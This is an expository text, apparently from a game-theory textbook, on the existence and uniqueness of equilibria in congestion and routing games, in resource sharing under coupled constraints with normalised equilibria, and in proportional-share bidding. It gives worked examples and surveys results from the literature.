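Suppose each of n players sends 1 unit along one route, and each link's latency depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal proved that such a game always has a pure equilibrium, even if the players have different origins and destinations.

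The proof uses a potential function, which assigns a number to each profile. When one player switches routes, this number changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. A link with k users contributes ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(k) to the potential, where ℓ is the link's latency function, and the potential is the total over all links. It is a version of Beckmann's function for players who cannot split their traffic, with a sum in place of the area under the latency curve.

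Suppose one player switches routes. On each link the player joins, the number of users rises from k to k + 1, so the potential increases by ℓ(k + 1), the player's new latency there. On each link the player leaves, the number falls from k to k − 1, so the potential decreases by ℓ(k), the player's old latency there. Links on both routes are unaffected. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the player's total latency.

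There are finitely many profiles, so one of them has the lowest potential. No player can lower their cost there, because that would lower the potential too, so this profile is an equilibrium. For the same reason, players who keep making improving moves one at a time eventually stop at an equilibrium. Both results hold whether the latencies rise or fall with the load.

For the three drivers, the potentials are as follows.

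| Drivers on A and B | Potential |
|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| (2, 1) | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| (0, 3) | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 |

The potential is lowest at (2, 1), where every driver has latency 2. A driver who moved from A to B would have latency 4, and the driver on B would have latency 3 after moving to A. If all three drivers start on A, one can move to B, which lowers that driver's latency from 3 to 2 and the potential by 1.

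An equilibrium need not have the lowest possible potential. In an example of Rosenthal's, two drivers can each take one of two roads whose latency is the square of the number of users, and driver 2 has an extra cost of 1 on the second road. If driver 1 takes the first road and driver 2 takes the second, their costs are 1 and 2. Either driver's cost would rise to 4 if they switched alone, so this is an equilibrium, and its potential is 3. Swapping roads gives another equilibrium, with potential 2.

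Solving a continuous model and rounding the answer can also mislead. Rosenthal describes six drivers who leave the same place for six destinations. Each has a direct road with latency 40 times the square of its load. Each can also go through a junction, where the shared road has latency 7 plus its load and the remaining roads have zero latency. A driver who goes through the junction has a latency of at most 13, and one who goes directly has a latency of 40, so all six use the junction. If we replace each driver with a stream of negligible travellers, half of each stream goes directly, because both latencies are then 10, and the load at the junction is 3 instead of 6. If each driver were a player who could split 1 unit of traffic between the two routes, the load at the junction would be about 4.1.

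### Players of different sizes

The potential argument can fail when players have different sizes, because the total it uses can depend on the order in which they join. Suppose players of size 1 and 2 join a link one at a time, and each adds to the total its size times the latency at the new load. If the latency equals the load z, the total is 1·1 + 2·3 = 7 if the small player joins first and 2·2 + 1·3 = 7 if the large one does. If the latency is z², the totals are 1·1 + 2·9 = 19 and 2·4 + 1·9 = 17.

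The proof needs each link's total to be the same whatever order the players join in. We can then treat a player who switches routes as the last to join every link, so that its share of the total is its own cost. Straight-line latencies meet this condition. Added up over all links, the totals then give the function that an equilibrium minimises in a splittable game with such latencies. An unsplittable game with straight-line latencies therefore has a pure equilibrium on any network, whatever the players' sizes. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis proved this in 2005.

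It also works for latencies of the form a·eᶜᶻ + b, if c is the same on every link. Suppose c is positive, and multiply the latency by 1 − e⁻ᶜʷ instead of by the player's size w. When a player of size w joins and brings the load to z, the exponential part of the latency contributes

(1 − e⁻ᶜʷ)·eᶜᶻ = eᶜᶻ − eᶜ⁽ᶻ⁻ʷ⁾

times a. These differences add up to eᶜᶻ − 1 in any order, where z is now the final load. If c varied between links, a player would have a different multiplier on each link, and the sum would no longer follow the player's cost.

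### A network without a pure equilibrium

Libman and Orda published the first example of a network without a pure equilibrium in 2001. *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2015) gives a version with simple latencies. In this version, player 1 sends 1 unit and player 2 sends 2 units from O to D, and both can pass through towns U and V.

| Link | Latency at load z |
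|---|---|
| O to U | (9/8)z² |
| O to V | 27 |
| U to V | 15z |
| U to D | 32 |
| V to D | 5z |
| O to D | 31z |

The four routes are OUD, OVD, OUVD and the direct link OD. In each of the four profiles below, one player can lower its latency by switching routes, and these switches form a cycle.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Improving move |
|---|---|---|
| OUVD | OUD | Player 2 switches to OVD, from 42.125 to 42 |
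| OUVD | OVD | Player 1 switches to OD, from 31.125 to 31 |
| OD | OVD | Player 2 switches to OUD, from 37 to 36.5 |
| OD | OUD | Player 1 switches to OUVD, from 31 to 30.125 |

No other profile is an equilibrium either. Player 2's latency is always at most 42 on OVD, but at least 44.5 on OUVD and at least 62 on OD, so in an equilibrium it would use OUD or OVD. Player 1's best response to OUD is OUVD, and its best response to OVD is OD. Any equilibrium would therefore have to be one of the four profiles in the table.

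All six latencies pass the test for splittable games, so Rosen's theorem would guarantee a pure equilibrium if the players could split their traffic. If they randomise instead, one equilibrium has player 1 taking OUVD with probability 0.8 and OD otherwise, and player 2 taking OVD with probability 7/8 and OUD otherwise.

The result depends on small differences in the latencies. If the coefficient 9/8 is lowered to 10/9, player 2 no longer gains from the first switch in the table, and OUVD with OUD is an equilibrium. Even with 9/8, player 2 gains only 0.3% from that switch, so a modeller who accepts approximate equilibria could accept OUVD with OUD. According to *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020), if the latencies are polynomials of degree d, there is always a profile at which no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of d. In some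 two-player games with polynomial latencies, however, at every profile some player can cut its cost by a factor of about 1.15.

Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, propose the sink equilibrium as a different solution concept for games like this one. It is a set of profiles in which best-response moves can lead from any profile to any other but never out of the set. Every finite game has one. In this game it is the cycle of four profiles.

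### Which latencies guarantee an equilibrium

Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, worked out which sets of continuous latency functions guarantee a pure equilibrium whatever the players' sizes and available routes. With three or more players, the guarantee holds exactly when all the latencies are straight lines, or all have the form a·eᶜᶻ + b with the same c. With two players, it holds exactly when each latency only rises or only falls with the load, and any two non-constant latencies ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ satisfy ℓ₁ = aℓ₂ + b for some numbers a and b. Milchtaich's example fails this condition because it uses both z² and z.

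Adding a third player can eliminate the equilibrium even if every link has the same latency. Harks and Klimm give an example with six links, each with latency z³, in which each player chooses a set of links. Player 1 has size 1 and uses links 1, 2 and 3 or links 4, 5 and 6. Player 2 has size 2 and uses links 1, 2 and 4 or links 3, 5 and 6. Player 3 has size 1 and always uses links 3 and 4.

If players 1 and 2 both use their first sets, player 2 can lower its latency from 81 to 80 by switching to its second set. That raises player 1's latency to 66, and player 1 can lower it to 62 by switching too. Player 2's latency is then 81 again, so it returns to its first set and lowers its latency to 80. Player 1 does the same to lower its latency from 66 to 62, which brings both players back to their first sets. These are the only four profiles, so in every profile one player can lower its latency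 by switching.

For positive latencies, the condition for three or more players stays the same if we consider only networks with one-way links. The standard road formula of degree 4 and the queueing latency 1/(C − z) both fail this condition, so neither guarantees an equilibrium. A particular game with these latencies may still have one, but checking can be hard. Milchtaich proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even with two players, so no known method is fast on every large network.

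Parallel links are much easier. If latencies never fall as the load rises and every player can use every link, we can build an equilibrium by placing the players one at a time, largest first, each on the link that is best for it at that moment. When a new player joins a link, the players already there don't want to leave. They are at least as large as the new player, so any other link would be at least as slow for them as for the new player, who preferred this one. Players on other links have no new reason to move, because only the new player's link has become slower. Milchtaich also shows that on parallel links any sequence of improving moves ends, even if some links are closed to some players.

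All of these results assume that a link has the same latency for every player. If latencies differ between players, a pure equilibrium is guaranteed to exist on parallel links when the players have equal sizes, but not when their sizes differ.

### Sending traffic in packets

Some players can divide their demand, but only into whole packets, such as trucks or data connections. A player whose demand is a single packet must choose one route. As packets shrink, the game approaches the one in which players can split their demand freely.

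Each player has finitely many ways to assign its packets, so Rosen's theorem again doesn't apply to pure choices. Rosenthal gave an example without a pure equilibrium, in which the players are two taxi dispatchers. Player 1 sends one vehicle from A to B, and player 2 sends two from A to C. The road from A to B has latency 5, 7 or 9 when one, two or three vehicles use it, and the road from A to C has latency 0, 6 or 7. The road from B to C has latency 4 for one vehicle and more for two, and the road from C to B has latency 0.

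If player 1 goes directly to B, player 2 does best by sending one vehicle each way, for a total latency of 11 instead of 12. Player 1 then prefers to go through C, which lowers its latency from 7 to 6. Player 2 responds by sending both vehicles directly to C, for a total latency of 14 instead of 15. Player 1 then returns to the direct road, which lowers its latency from 7 to 5, and the cycle starts again. Player 2 never gains by sending both vehicles through B.

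The road from A to C would fail the test for splittable games, because load × latency is 0, 12 and 21 for one, two and three vehicles, which is not convex. So indivisible packets aren't the only difficulty in this example. But convexity doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when packets are indivisible. Milchtaich's example has no equilibrium, even though its latencies are convex and each player sends a single packet, with packets of different sizes.

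Pure equilibria are known to exist in some packet games:

- If latencies are straight lines and the same for all players, the function that splittable games minimise is also a potential for packet games on any network.
- On parallel links, Tran-Thanh and colleagues proved existence for latencies that are non-negative, convex, never falling and the same for all players.
- Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, gives an algorithm that finds an equilibrium when each player has its own straight-line latencies with positive slopes. The strategy sets must be polymatroids, a class that includes parallel links with a limit on each player's traffic per link, but not networks in general.

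Dunkel and Schulz proved in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* that deciding whether a game on a general network has a pure equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, whether or not players may divide their flow into whole units.

### How close packet equilibria are to the splittable one

If the two haulage firms can split their traffic freely, each sends 4 units north, but if they must send multiples of a packet size k, they have several equilibria.

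| Packet size | Equilibria (units north from A and B) |
|---|---|
| 6 | (6, 6), (6, 0), (0, 6) |
| 3 | (3, 3), (3, 6), (6, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 4), (2, 6), (6, 2) |
| 1 | (4, 4), (3, 5), (5, 3) |

If the packet size k divides 6, the amount each firm sends north in any equilibrium is at most one packet away from 4. Suppose A sends 4 + u north and B sends 4 + v. If A could split its traffic freely, its best response would be 4 − v/2. A's cost is a parabola, so its best multiple of k is the one nearest to 4 − v/2, which is at most k/2 away. Therefore u + v/2 lies between −k/2 and k/2, and by symmetry so does v + u/2. Subtracting half of the second expression from the first leaves 3u/4, which must lie between −3k/4 and 3k/4, so u lies between −k and k. The same holds for v.

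Harks proves a general result of this kind for polymatroid strategy sets and straight-line latencies with positive slopes. With n players and m links, the load on any link in a packet equilibrium differs from the splittable load by at most a constant times n·m²·k, where k is the packet size. A single player's traffic on a link differs by at most a constant times n·m³·k. Neither bound depends on the slopes or intercepts of the latencies. The paper uses these bounds to compute the splittable equilibrium exactly ("Computing the equilibrium and checking the answer").

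*Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* (Altman and Touati, 2015) studies a network with overlapping routes, in which two computing centres can process jobs locally or forward them to each other. For one choice of latencies, each centre forwards a third of its jobs in the splittable equilibrium. If each must divide its jobs into four equal packets, there is one equilibrium in which both forward a quarter and another in which both forward half. As the packets shrink, the equilibria again approach the splittable one.

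### Choosing an existence argument

The table assumes that each link has the same latency for all players.

| Model | Argument | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Players split freely, and latencies pass the test for splittable games | Rosen's theorem | Pure |
| Infinitely many negligible travellers, continuous latencies | Minimum of Beckmann's function | Wardrop |
| Whole routes, equal sizes | Potential function | Pure |
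| Whole routes, any sizes, straight-line latencies or exponentials with a common c | Potential function with a multiplier for each player | Pure |
| Whole routes, any sizes, parallel links, latencies that never fall | Place the largest players first | Pure |
| Packets, straight-line latencies | Potential function | Pure |
| Packets, parallel links, convex latencies that never fall | Theorem of Tran-Thanh and colleagues | Pure |
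| Any other model with finitely many routes or packets | Nash's theorem | Mixed, and perhaps pure |

In a small game of the last kind, we can look for a pure equilibrium by checking every profile, as in Milchtaich's example.

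## Sharing a limited resource

Players in a resource-sharing game choose how much of the resource to use, whereas in most of the routing games they had a fixed amount of traffic and chose where to send it. The resource may get worse as total use grows, as a busy wireless channel does. It may instead have a hard limit on total use, or an operator may divide it among the players according to their bids. Rosen's theorem applies directly in the first two cases, but bidding needs a further argument because payoffs are discontinuous at the point where all bids are zero.

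### A resource that gets worse with use

Suppose two users share a wireless channel, and user i chooses an amount of use xᵢ between 0 and 1. Each unit of use is worth 1 − x₁ − x₂, so user i's payoff is xᵢ(1 − x₁ − x₂).

Each strategy set is the interval from 0 to 1, which is convex and compact. The payoffs are polynomials, so they are continuous. The coefficient of x₁² in user 1's payoff is −1, so the payoff is concave in x₁, and the same holds for user 2. The game therefore has an equilibrium.

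User 1's best response is x₁ = (1 − x₂)/2, and user 2's is x₂ = (1 − x₁)/2. Both hold only at x₁ = x₂ = 1/3, where each user gets a payoff of 1/9. If they cooperated, each would use 1/4 and get 1/8. But if one user keeps to 1/4, the other does best by using 3/8, which raises its own payoff to 9/64 ≈ 0.141 and cuts the first user's to 3/32 ≈ 0.094.

This is the earlier game between two producers, with 1 in place of 12. Berridge and Krawczyk's *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria* gives the general solution. If the payoff is xᵢ(A − ρ(x₁ + x₂)), each player takes A/(3ρ) and earns A²/(9ρ).

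By the same check, n users each take 1/(n + 1) in equilibrium and together earn n/(n + 1)². Ten users earn about 0.083 in total, a third of the 0.25 they could earn by cooperating. Economists call this kind of overuse the tragedy of the commons.

The formula gives negative payoffs when total use exceeds 1. If the channel instead stops working at that point, each unit is worth zero, as when the producers' price can't fall below zero. The split (1/3, 1/3) is still an equilibrium, but now (1, 1) is one too, because nothing gets through and neither user can change that alone.

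### A hard limit on the total

Suppose instead that the resource works perfectly up to its capacity of 1, and the users must keep x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Each user wants the whole capacity, and user i's payoff is −½(xᵢ − 1)². If user 2 takes 0.6, user 1 can take at most 0.4. A limit that makes one user's options depend on the other's choice is a coupled constraint. Researchers now call such a game a generalised Nash equilibrium problem and its solutions generalised Nash equilibria.

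Rosen's theorem requires the set S of allowed profiles, taken as a whole, to be convex and compact. Here S is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which meets both conditions. The payoffs are continuous, and each user's payoff is concave in their own choice, so an equilibrium exists. The proof uses the summed function from "How the proof works" because the users' separate best responses can combine into a profile outside S.

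User 1's payoff increases with x₁ up to x₁ = 1, so its best response is to take all the capacity user 2 leaves, and the same holds for user 2. Every split that uses the whole capacity is therefore an equilibrium, including (1/2, 1/2), (0.1, 0.9) and even (0, 1).

Altman and colleagues describe the same situation for players who claim shares of research money, time on a radio channel or permitted radio interference. If every player always wants more, the equilibria are exactly the splits that use up the whole resource. According to *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017), one should expect a continuum of equilibria under a coupled constraint even when the players' payoffs meet strong monotonicity conditions.

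The model also doesn't specify what happens if both users claim 0.7. The definition of equilibrium compares only profiles that respect the limit, so the model assumes that something outside the game enforces the limit.

### Shadow prices and normalised equilibria

According to *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022), Rosen singled out some of these equilibria because there were so many. He did this by comparing how much each player would gain if the limit were loosened slightly.

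A player's shadow price for a limit is the rate at which their payoff would rise if the limit were loosened slightly while the others' choices stayed fixed. It is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint in the player's own maximisation. In the example, the slope of user i's payoff is 1 − xᵢ, so at the split (x₁, 1 − x₁), user 1's shadow price is 1 − x₁ and user 2's is x₁.

Give each player a positive weight rᵢ. An equilibrium is a normalised equilibrium for these weights if there is a single number u ≥ 0 such that every player's shadow price is

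uᵢ = u/rᵢ.

Berridge and Krawczyk, like Altman and colleagues, give Rosen's definition in this form. Each player's shadow price is inversely proportional to that player's weight, so a player with a larger weight has a lower shadow price on the shared limit.

In the example, the condition is r₁(1 − x₁) = r₂x₁, which gives x₁ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂). Weights (1, 1) give the split (1/2, 1/2), where both shadow prices are 1/2. Weights (1, 3) give (1/4, 3/4), where the shadow prices are 3/4 and 1/4. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so (2, 6) gives the same result as (1, 3).

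A normalised equilibrium exists for every choice of positive weights. The proof is the same as the existence proof, except that player i's term in the summed function is multiplied by rᵢ. At the fixed point, the weighted sum has one shadow price u for the limit. Player i's payoff is multiplied by rᵢ in that sum, so the player's own shadow price is u/rᵢ.

In the haulage example, the firms' costs interact and the north road has a 7-unit limit. Any split of the 7 units that gives each firm between 2 and 5 is an equilibrium. With equal weights, the normalised equilibrium is (3.5, 3.5), the fixed point found earlier. At (4, 3), firm A would save 2 for each extra unit of room and firm B would save 4, so (4, 3) is the normalised equilibrium for weights (2, 1).

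The extreme splits are not normalised for any weights. At (5, 2), firm A already sends as much north as it wants, so its shadow price is 0, while firm B's is 6. No positive weights make 0 and 6 fit the formula. The split (0, 1) of the unit capacity is not normalised for the same reason. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) states that, with a single shared limit, an equilibrium is normalised for some weights if the limit binds and every player's shadow price is positive.

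With two shared limits, some equilibria no longer correspond to any single pair of weights. Suppose the two users share two resources, each with capacity 1, and have the same payoff on each. If they split the first (1/2, 1/2) and the second (1/4, 3/4), they are in equilibrium and all shadow prices are positive. But the first split requires equal weights and the second requires weights (1, 3), so no single pair produces both.

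Conventions for these results differ between papers. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) makes the shadow prices proportional to its parameters β, so β is 1/r, and β = (1, 3) would give the split (3/4, 1/4). *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses "normalised" only for the equilibrium with equal shadow prices. Others call this the variational equilibrium because it solves the variational inequality over S. With unequal weights, we multiply each player's gradient by the player's weight and solve the same inequality.

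### Choosing the weights

The game does not determine the weights, so someone has to choose them. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* interprets them as a division of the burden of meeting the limit, and explains that modellers usually divide this burden equally when all players contribute equally to the total.

*Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* points out that equal weights have become so standard that many papers don't mention assuming them. The assumption can produce odd results. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) gives an example with three cars where car 3's goal is for car 1 to finish ahead of car 2, and car 2 may not pass car 3. One would expect car 3 to block car 2, but with equal shadow prices it speeds up to make room, because the assumption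 makes it share the burden of keeping car 2 behind it.

Some recent work on robots sets the weights deliberately. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) uses a coefficient between 0 and 1 to divide responsibility for a shared constraint unequally between two players. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) considers robots when either could give way. A robot with a larger share of responsibility faces a higher shadow price for the constraint, and changing the shares selects a different equilibrium. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* starts from a fairness criterion, such as the Nash bargaining solution, and searches for weights that satisfy it.

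A regulator can set the weights through fines. Suppose user i must pay tᵢ for every unit by which total use exceeds 1, but can otherwise take any amount. At the split (x₁, 1 − x₁), user 1 would gain 1 − x₁ per extra unit by taking slightly more, and would pay t₁ per extra unit in fines. User 1 therefore has no reason to change its use if t₁ is at least 1 − x₁, and user 2 has none if t₂ is at least x₁. With fines of 1/2 each, the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). With fines of 3/4 for user 1 and 1/4 for user 2, it is (1/4, 3/4).

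Heavier fines don't work better. If both fines are 1, every split is an equilibrium again. Such fines enforce the limit but don't determine which split the players reach. To single out one split, the regulator needs fines equal to the shadow prices, which requires knowing the players' payoffs.

### Pollution in a river basin

Berridge and Krawczyk apply these ideas to three firms on a river. Firm j produces xⱼ and sells it at a price of 3 − 0.01(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). Firm 1's costs are 0.1x₁ + 0.01x₁², firm 2's are 0.12x₂ + 0.05x₂² and firm 3's are 0.15x₃ + 0.01x₃². The local authority measures pollution at two stations and allows at most 100 at each. Pollution at the first station is 3.25x₁ + 1.25x₂ + 4.125x₃, and the second has a similar formula.

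The limits are linear and every coefficient is positive, so the set of allowed outputs is convex and compact. Each firm's profit is quadratic in its own output, with a negative coefficient on the square, so it is concave. An equilibrium therefore exists. The table compares the normalised equilibrium for equal weights with the equilibrium without pollution limits.

| Firm | Pollution per unit at station 1 | Output without limits | Output with limits | Profit without limits | Profit with limits |
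|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 55.4 | 21.1 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 4.125 | 53.7 | 2.7 | 57.6 | 6.6 |

Without limits, pollution at the first station would be about 420. With limits, it equals the first station's limit of 100, while pollution at the second station is about 81, so only the first limit binds. Firm 3 pollutes most per unit and almost shuts down. Firm 2 pollutes least per unit, and its profit doubles because the other firms' cuts raise the price.

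Each firm's marginal profit, divided by its pollution per unit of output at the first station, is about 0.574, which is the common shadow price. Berridge and Krawczyk print 0.5774, which appears to be a slip. They propose charging each firm the shadow price for every unit of pollution above 100 at the first station. The firms then need no separate limit, because their outputs in the table are an equilibrium of the taxed game. Producing slightly more would add as much tax as profit, and producing less would reduce profit without saving any tax.

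The equal weights are a policy choice here too. Other weights would still keep pollution at or below 100 but divide the cuts differently among the firms.

### Dividing a resource in proportion to bids

An operator who doesn't know what the resource is worth to each user can ask for bids. In a scheme based on Frank Kelly's 1997 proposal for network capacity, each user i pays a bid bᵢ ≥ 0 and receives a share of the capacity equal to bᵢ divided by the sum of all bids. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, note that the same rule describes a raffle and that computer scientists have used it to share processing time.

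Suppose the capacity is 1, and the whole of it is worth 1 to user 1 and 2 to user 2, with smaller shares worth proportionally less. If at least one of them bids, the payoffs are

b₁/(b₁ + b₂) − b₁ and 2b₂/(b₁ + b₂) − b₂.

If nobody bids, nobody gets anything and both payoffs are 0.

The strategy sets are convex but unbounded. User 1 never gains by bidding more than 1, and user 2 never gains by bidding more than 2, so we can limit their bids to [0, 1] and [0, 2]. If the other user bids s > 0, the second derivative of user i's payoff with respect to their own bid bᵢ is −2vᵢs/(bᵢ + s)³, where vᵢ is the value of the whole capacity to user i. This is negative, so the payoff is concave in bᵢ.

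Continuity fails only when both bids are zero. If both users bid the same tiny amount t, each gets half the capacity. If user 1 bids t and user 2 bids t², user 1's share approaches 1 as t shrinks. At t = 0 both get nothing. So Rosen's theorem doesn't apply directly, as *Equilibrium Dynamics in Market Games with Exchangeable and Divisible Resources* (Correa, Harks and colleagues, 2024) points out for a more general game. Altman and colleagues limit the bids as above and then cite Rosen's theorem, overlooking the discontinuity, although an equilibrium does exist.

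The jump can leave a bidder with no best choice. Johari and Tsitsiklis give the example of a single bidder, who gets the whole capacity for any positive bid and nothing for a bid of zero. Half of any positive bid would get the same capacity for less money.

With two bidders whose values are known, we can solve the game directly. Let S be the sum of the bids and xᵢ user i's share. The marginal cost of a bid is 1, and the marginal gain is vᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/S, so in equilibrium

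vᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = S

for every user who bids. The factor 1 − xᵢ appears because a higher bid also raises the price of the share that the user already has. In the example, 1 − x₁ = 2(1 − x₂) = 2x₁, so the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. The total S is 2/3 and the bids are 2/9 and 4/9. Both bids are positive and the payoffs are concave, so this is an equilibrium. The users' payoffs are 1/9 and 8/9.

### Repairing the jump

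When the value of a share to user i is a general function Uᵢ, we need an existence proof that covers the jump. We assume at least two users, and that each Uᵢ is strictly increasing, concave and continuously differentiable.

The simplest fix is to require a small minimum bid. La and Anantharam did this in 2000 by restricting bids to a range between two positive limits. The payoffs are continuous on that range, so Rosen's theorem applies. In the example, a minimum bid of 0.01 leaves the equilibrium at 2/9 and 4/9. If a user bids exactly the minimum at equilibrium, the result may not be an equilibrium of the original game, because that user might prefer to bid less.

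Maheswaran and Başar propose another repair, which adds a small constant ε to the sum of bids, as if the operator also bid ε. User i's share is then bᵢ/(S + ε), which is continuous everywhere, so Rosen's theorem gives an equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium bids are about 0.219 and 0.448 when ε = 0.01, and they tend to 2/9 and 4/9 as ε shrinks to zero.

We can conclude that this limit is an equilibrium only if it stays away from the jump in the payoffs, where all bids are zero. In the example, let Q = S + ε. The two equilibrium conditions together give Q + ε = 1.5Q², so Q is at least 2/3 and the bids can't all tend to zero. The payoffs are therefore continuous at the limit, so the inequalities that make each bid a best response still hold there.

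Reny's better-reply security condition lets us prove that an equilibrium exists without changing the game. We only need to check the point where both bids are zero. If bids approach zero and user 1's share approaches a number below 1, user 1 could bid a small fixed amount, such as 0.01, and get almost the whole resource, even if user 2 changed its bid very slightly. If user 1's share approaches 1, user 2 can do the same. One of the users can therefore always secure a gain, and since the payoffs are bounded and concave in a user's own bid, an equilibrium exists.

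Hajek and Gopalakrishnan proved without fixed points that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Their proof, which Johari and Tsitsiklis reproduce, starts from the condition Uᵢ′(xᵢ)(1 − xᵢ) = S. Each user is given a modified value function whose slope at x is Uᵢ′(x)(1 − x). This slope falls as x rises, so the function is strictly concave. The equilibrium shares are exactly those that maximise the sum of the modified values when the shares add up to 1. This sum has only one maximum, so the equilibrium is unique. In the example, the function to maximise is x₁ − x₁²/2 + 2x₂ − x₂², and its maximum is at (1/3, 2/3).

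### How much value the bidding loses

In the example, giving all the capacity to user 2 yields the highest total value, 2. The equilibrium yields 1/3 + 4/3 = 5/3, or 83% of that. Payments don't affect this comparison because they only move money from the users to the operator.

If the users ignored their own effect on the price, the allocation would be optimal, as Kelly proved in general. Here the price would be 2 and user 2 would buy all the capacity. But user 2 does better by bidding less, which leaves a third of the capacity to user 1.

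Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the equilibrium always yields at least 3/4 of the greatest possible total value, provided no user's value for an empty share is negative. They first show that the worst case occurs when each user's value is proportional to their share, as in our example. To see this, we can replace each user's value function with a straight line through the origin that has the function's slope at equilibrium. The equilibrium conditions depend only on these slopes, so the equilibrium stays the same, and the ratio of equilibrium value to best value doesn't rise.

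Now scale the values so that the highest is 1, and let x be the share of the user with that value. Any other user who bids has vᵢ = (1 − x)/(1 − xᵢ), by the equilibrium condition. The total value is lowest when the remaining capacity goes to many small users, whose values are then all close to 1 − x. The total is then

x + (1 − x)²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. So the worst case is one user with value 1 who gets half the capacity, and a crowd of users with values close to 1/2 who share the rest.

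The bound changes if the operator can supply more capacity at a cost. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that an equilibrium still exists, and that total value minus the cost of supply is then at most about 34% below its maximum.

Discounts can reduce the loss. If user i pays bᵢ/rᵢ instead of bᵢ, the equilibrium condition becomes rᵢvᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = S. With r = (1, 5), user 1's share falls from 1/3 to 1/11, and the total value rises to about 1.91. However, the operator has to know which user to favour, and it asks for bids because it may not know this.

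Altman and colleagues show that these discounts are the weights of a normalised equilibrium. The equilibrium belongs to a game in which users claim shares directly, the shares can add up to at most 1, and user i's payoff is the modified value function from the existence proof. If all users bid in the discounted scheme, their shares are the normalised equilibrium of this game for weights r, and the sum of their bids equals the number u in the definition.

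### Bidding on networks and reselling shares

On a network, the jump can leave the game with no equilibrium, even with many users. In an example from Johari and Tsitsiklis, every user needs capacity on two links in a row, the first with capacity 1 and the second with capacity 2. Users bid separately on each link, and a user's rate is the smaller of the two amounts received.

This game has no equilibrium, because some user can always do better by changing their bids. If both links receive bids, the amounts users get add up to 1 on the first link and 2 on the second. At least one user then has more on the second link than on the first, and could bid less on the second without losing any rate. If only one link receives bids, nobody gets a usable rate, so those who bid would rather withdraw. If neither link receives bids, any user could get the whole first link by bidding a tiny amount on both.

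The second link is never full, so its price should be zero, but at a price of zero nobody gets any of it. Johari and Tsitsiklis change the rules so that a user may request capacity on a link without paying if nobody else is paying for that link. They prove that an equilibrium then exists on any network, and that it still yields at least 3/4 of the maximum value.

Correa and colleagues study users who already own shares of several resources and sell them at the market price while they bid for new ones. The payoffs still jump at zero, and the paper proves that an equilibrium exists by checking better-reply security. For a single resource of capacity 1, if user i owns a share eᵢ at the start, the equilibrium condition for users who bid becomes

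vᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = (1 − eᵢ)S.

Owners care less about a high price, because they earn it back on what they sell.

Suppose users 1 and 2 start with the shares 1/3 and 2/3 that they won in the first auction, and trade again. Under the condition, user 1's new share is 1/5. If they keep trading, user 1's share falls to 1/9, then 1/17, and so on towards zero, and the total value approaches the optimum of 2. Correa and colleagues prove that repeated trading always brings the total value to the optimum unless a single player holds all of some resource. Such a player may keep it even if another player values it more.

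## Testing whether the equilibrium is unique

In the matching game from the opening section, each player has cost (x − y)² and a single best response to each choice the other can make. Yet every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. The two numbers can rise or fall together without raising either player's cost.

A test for uniqueness therefore has to limit how strongly the players affect one another, compared with how fast each player's marginal cost rises with their own choice. Shimkin points out that a network manager can steer users with prices much more easily when there is only one equilibrium.

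### Diagonal strict concavity

Rosen's condition compares the players' marginal costs at two profiles. Give each player i a positive weight rᵢ, and let Fᵣ(x) be the pseudogradient of the costs with player i's entries multiplied by rᵢ. A game has diagonal strict concavity if, for some choice of weights,

(Fᵣ(x) − Fᵣ(y))·(x − y) > 0

for every two different profiles x and y in S. Rosen stated the condition for payoffs, whose gradients have the opposite sign, so the inequality is reversed there. Some authors who work with costs call it diagonal strict convexity. With one player who picks one number, it means that marginal cost is strictly increasing.

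Suppose that the strategy sets are separate, and that x and y are both equilibria. Both satisfy the variational inequality from "How the proof works", even after we multiply each player's gradient by rᵢ, so Fᵣ(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 and Fᵣ(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives

(Fᵣ(x) − Fᵣ(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0,

which contradicts diagonal strict concavity unless x = y.

The matching game fails the condition because its pseudogradient, (2(x − y), 2(y − x)), stays the same when both players raise their numbers by the same amount.

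### The matrix test

Checking every pair of profiles is impractical, so people usually check derivatives. Let G be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which player i's weighted marginal cost changes with player j's choice. If players choose several numbers each, G has a row and a column for every number. For a vector u, write uᵀGu for the sum of all the terms uᵢGᵢⱼuⱼ. If u = x − y, then

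(Fᵣ(x) − Fᵣ(y))·u = ∫₀¹ uᵀG(y + tu)u dt.

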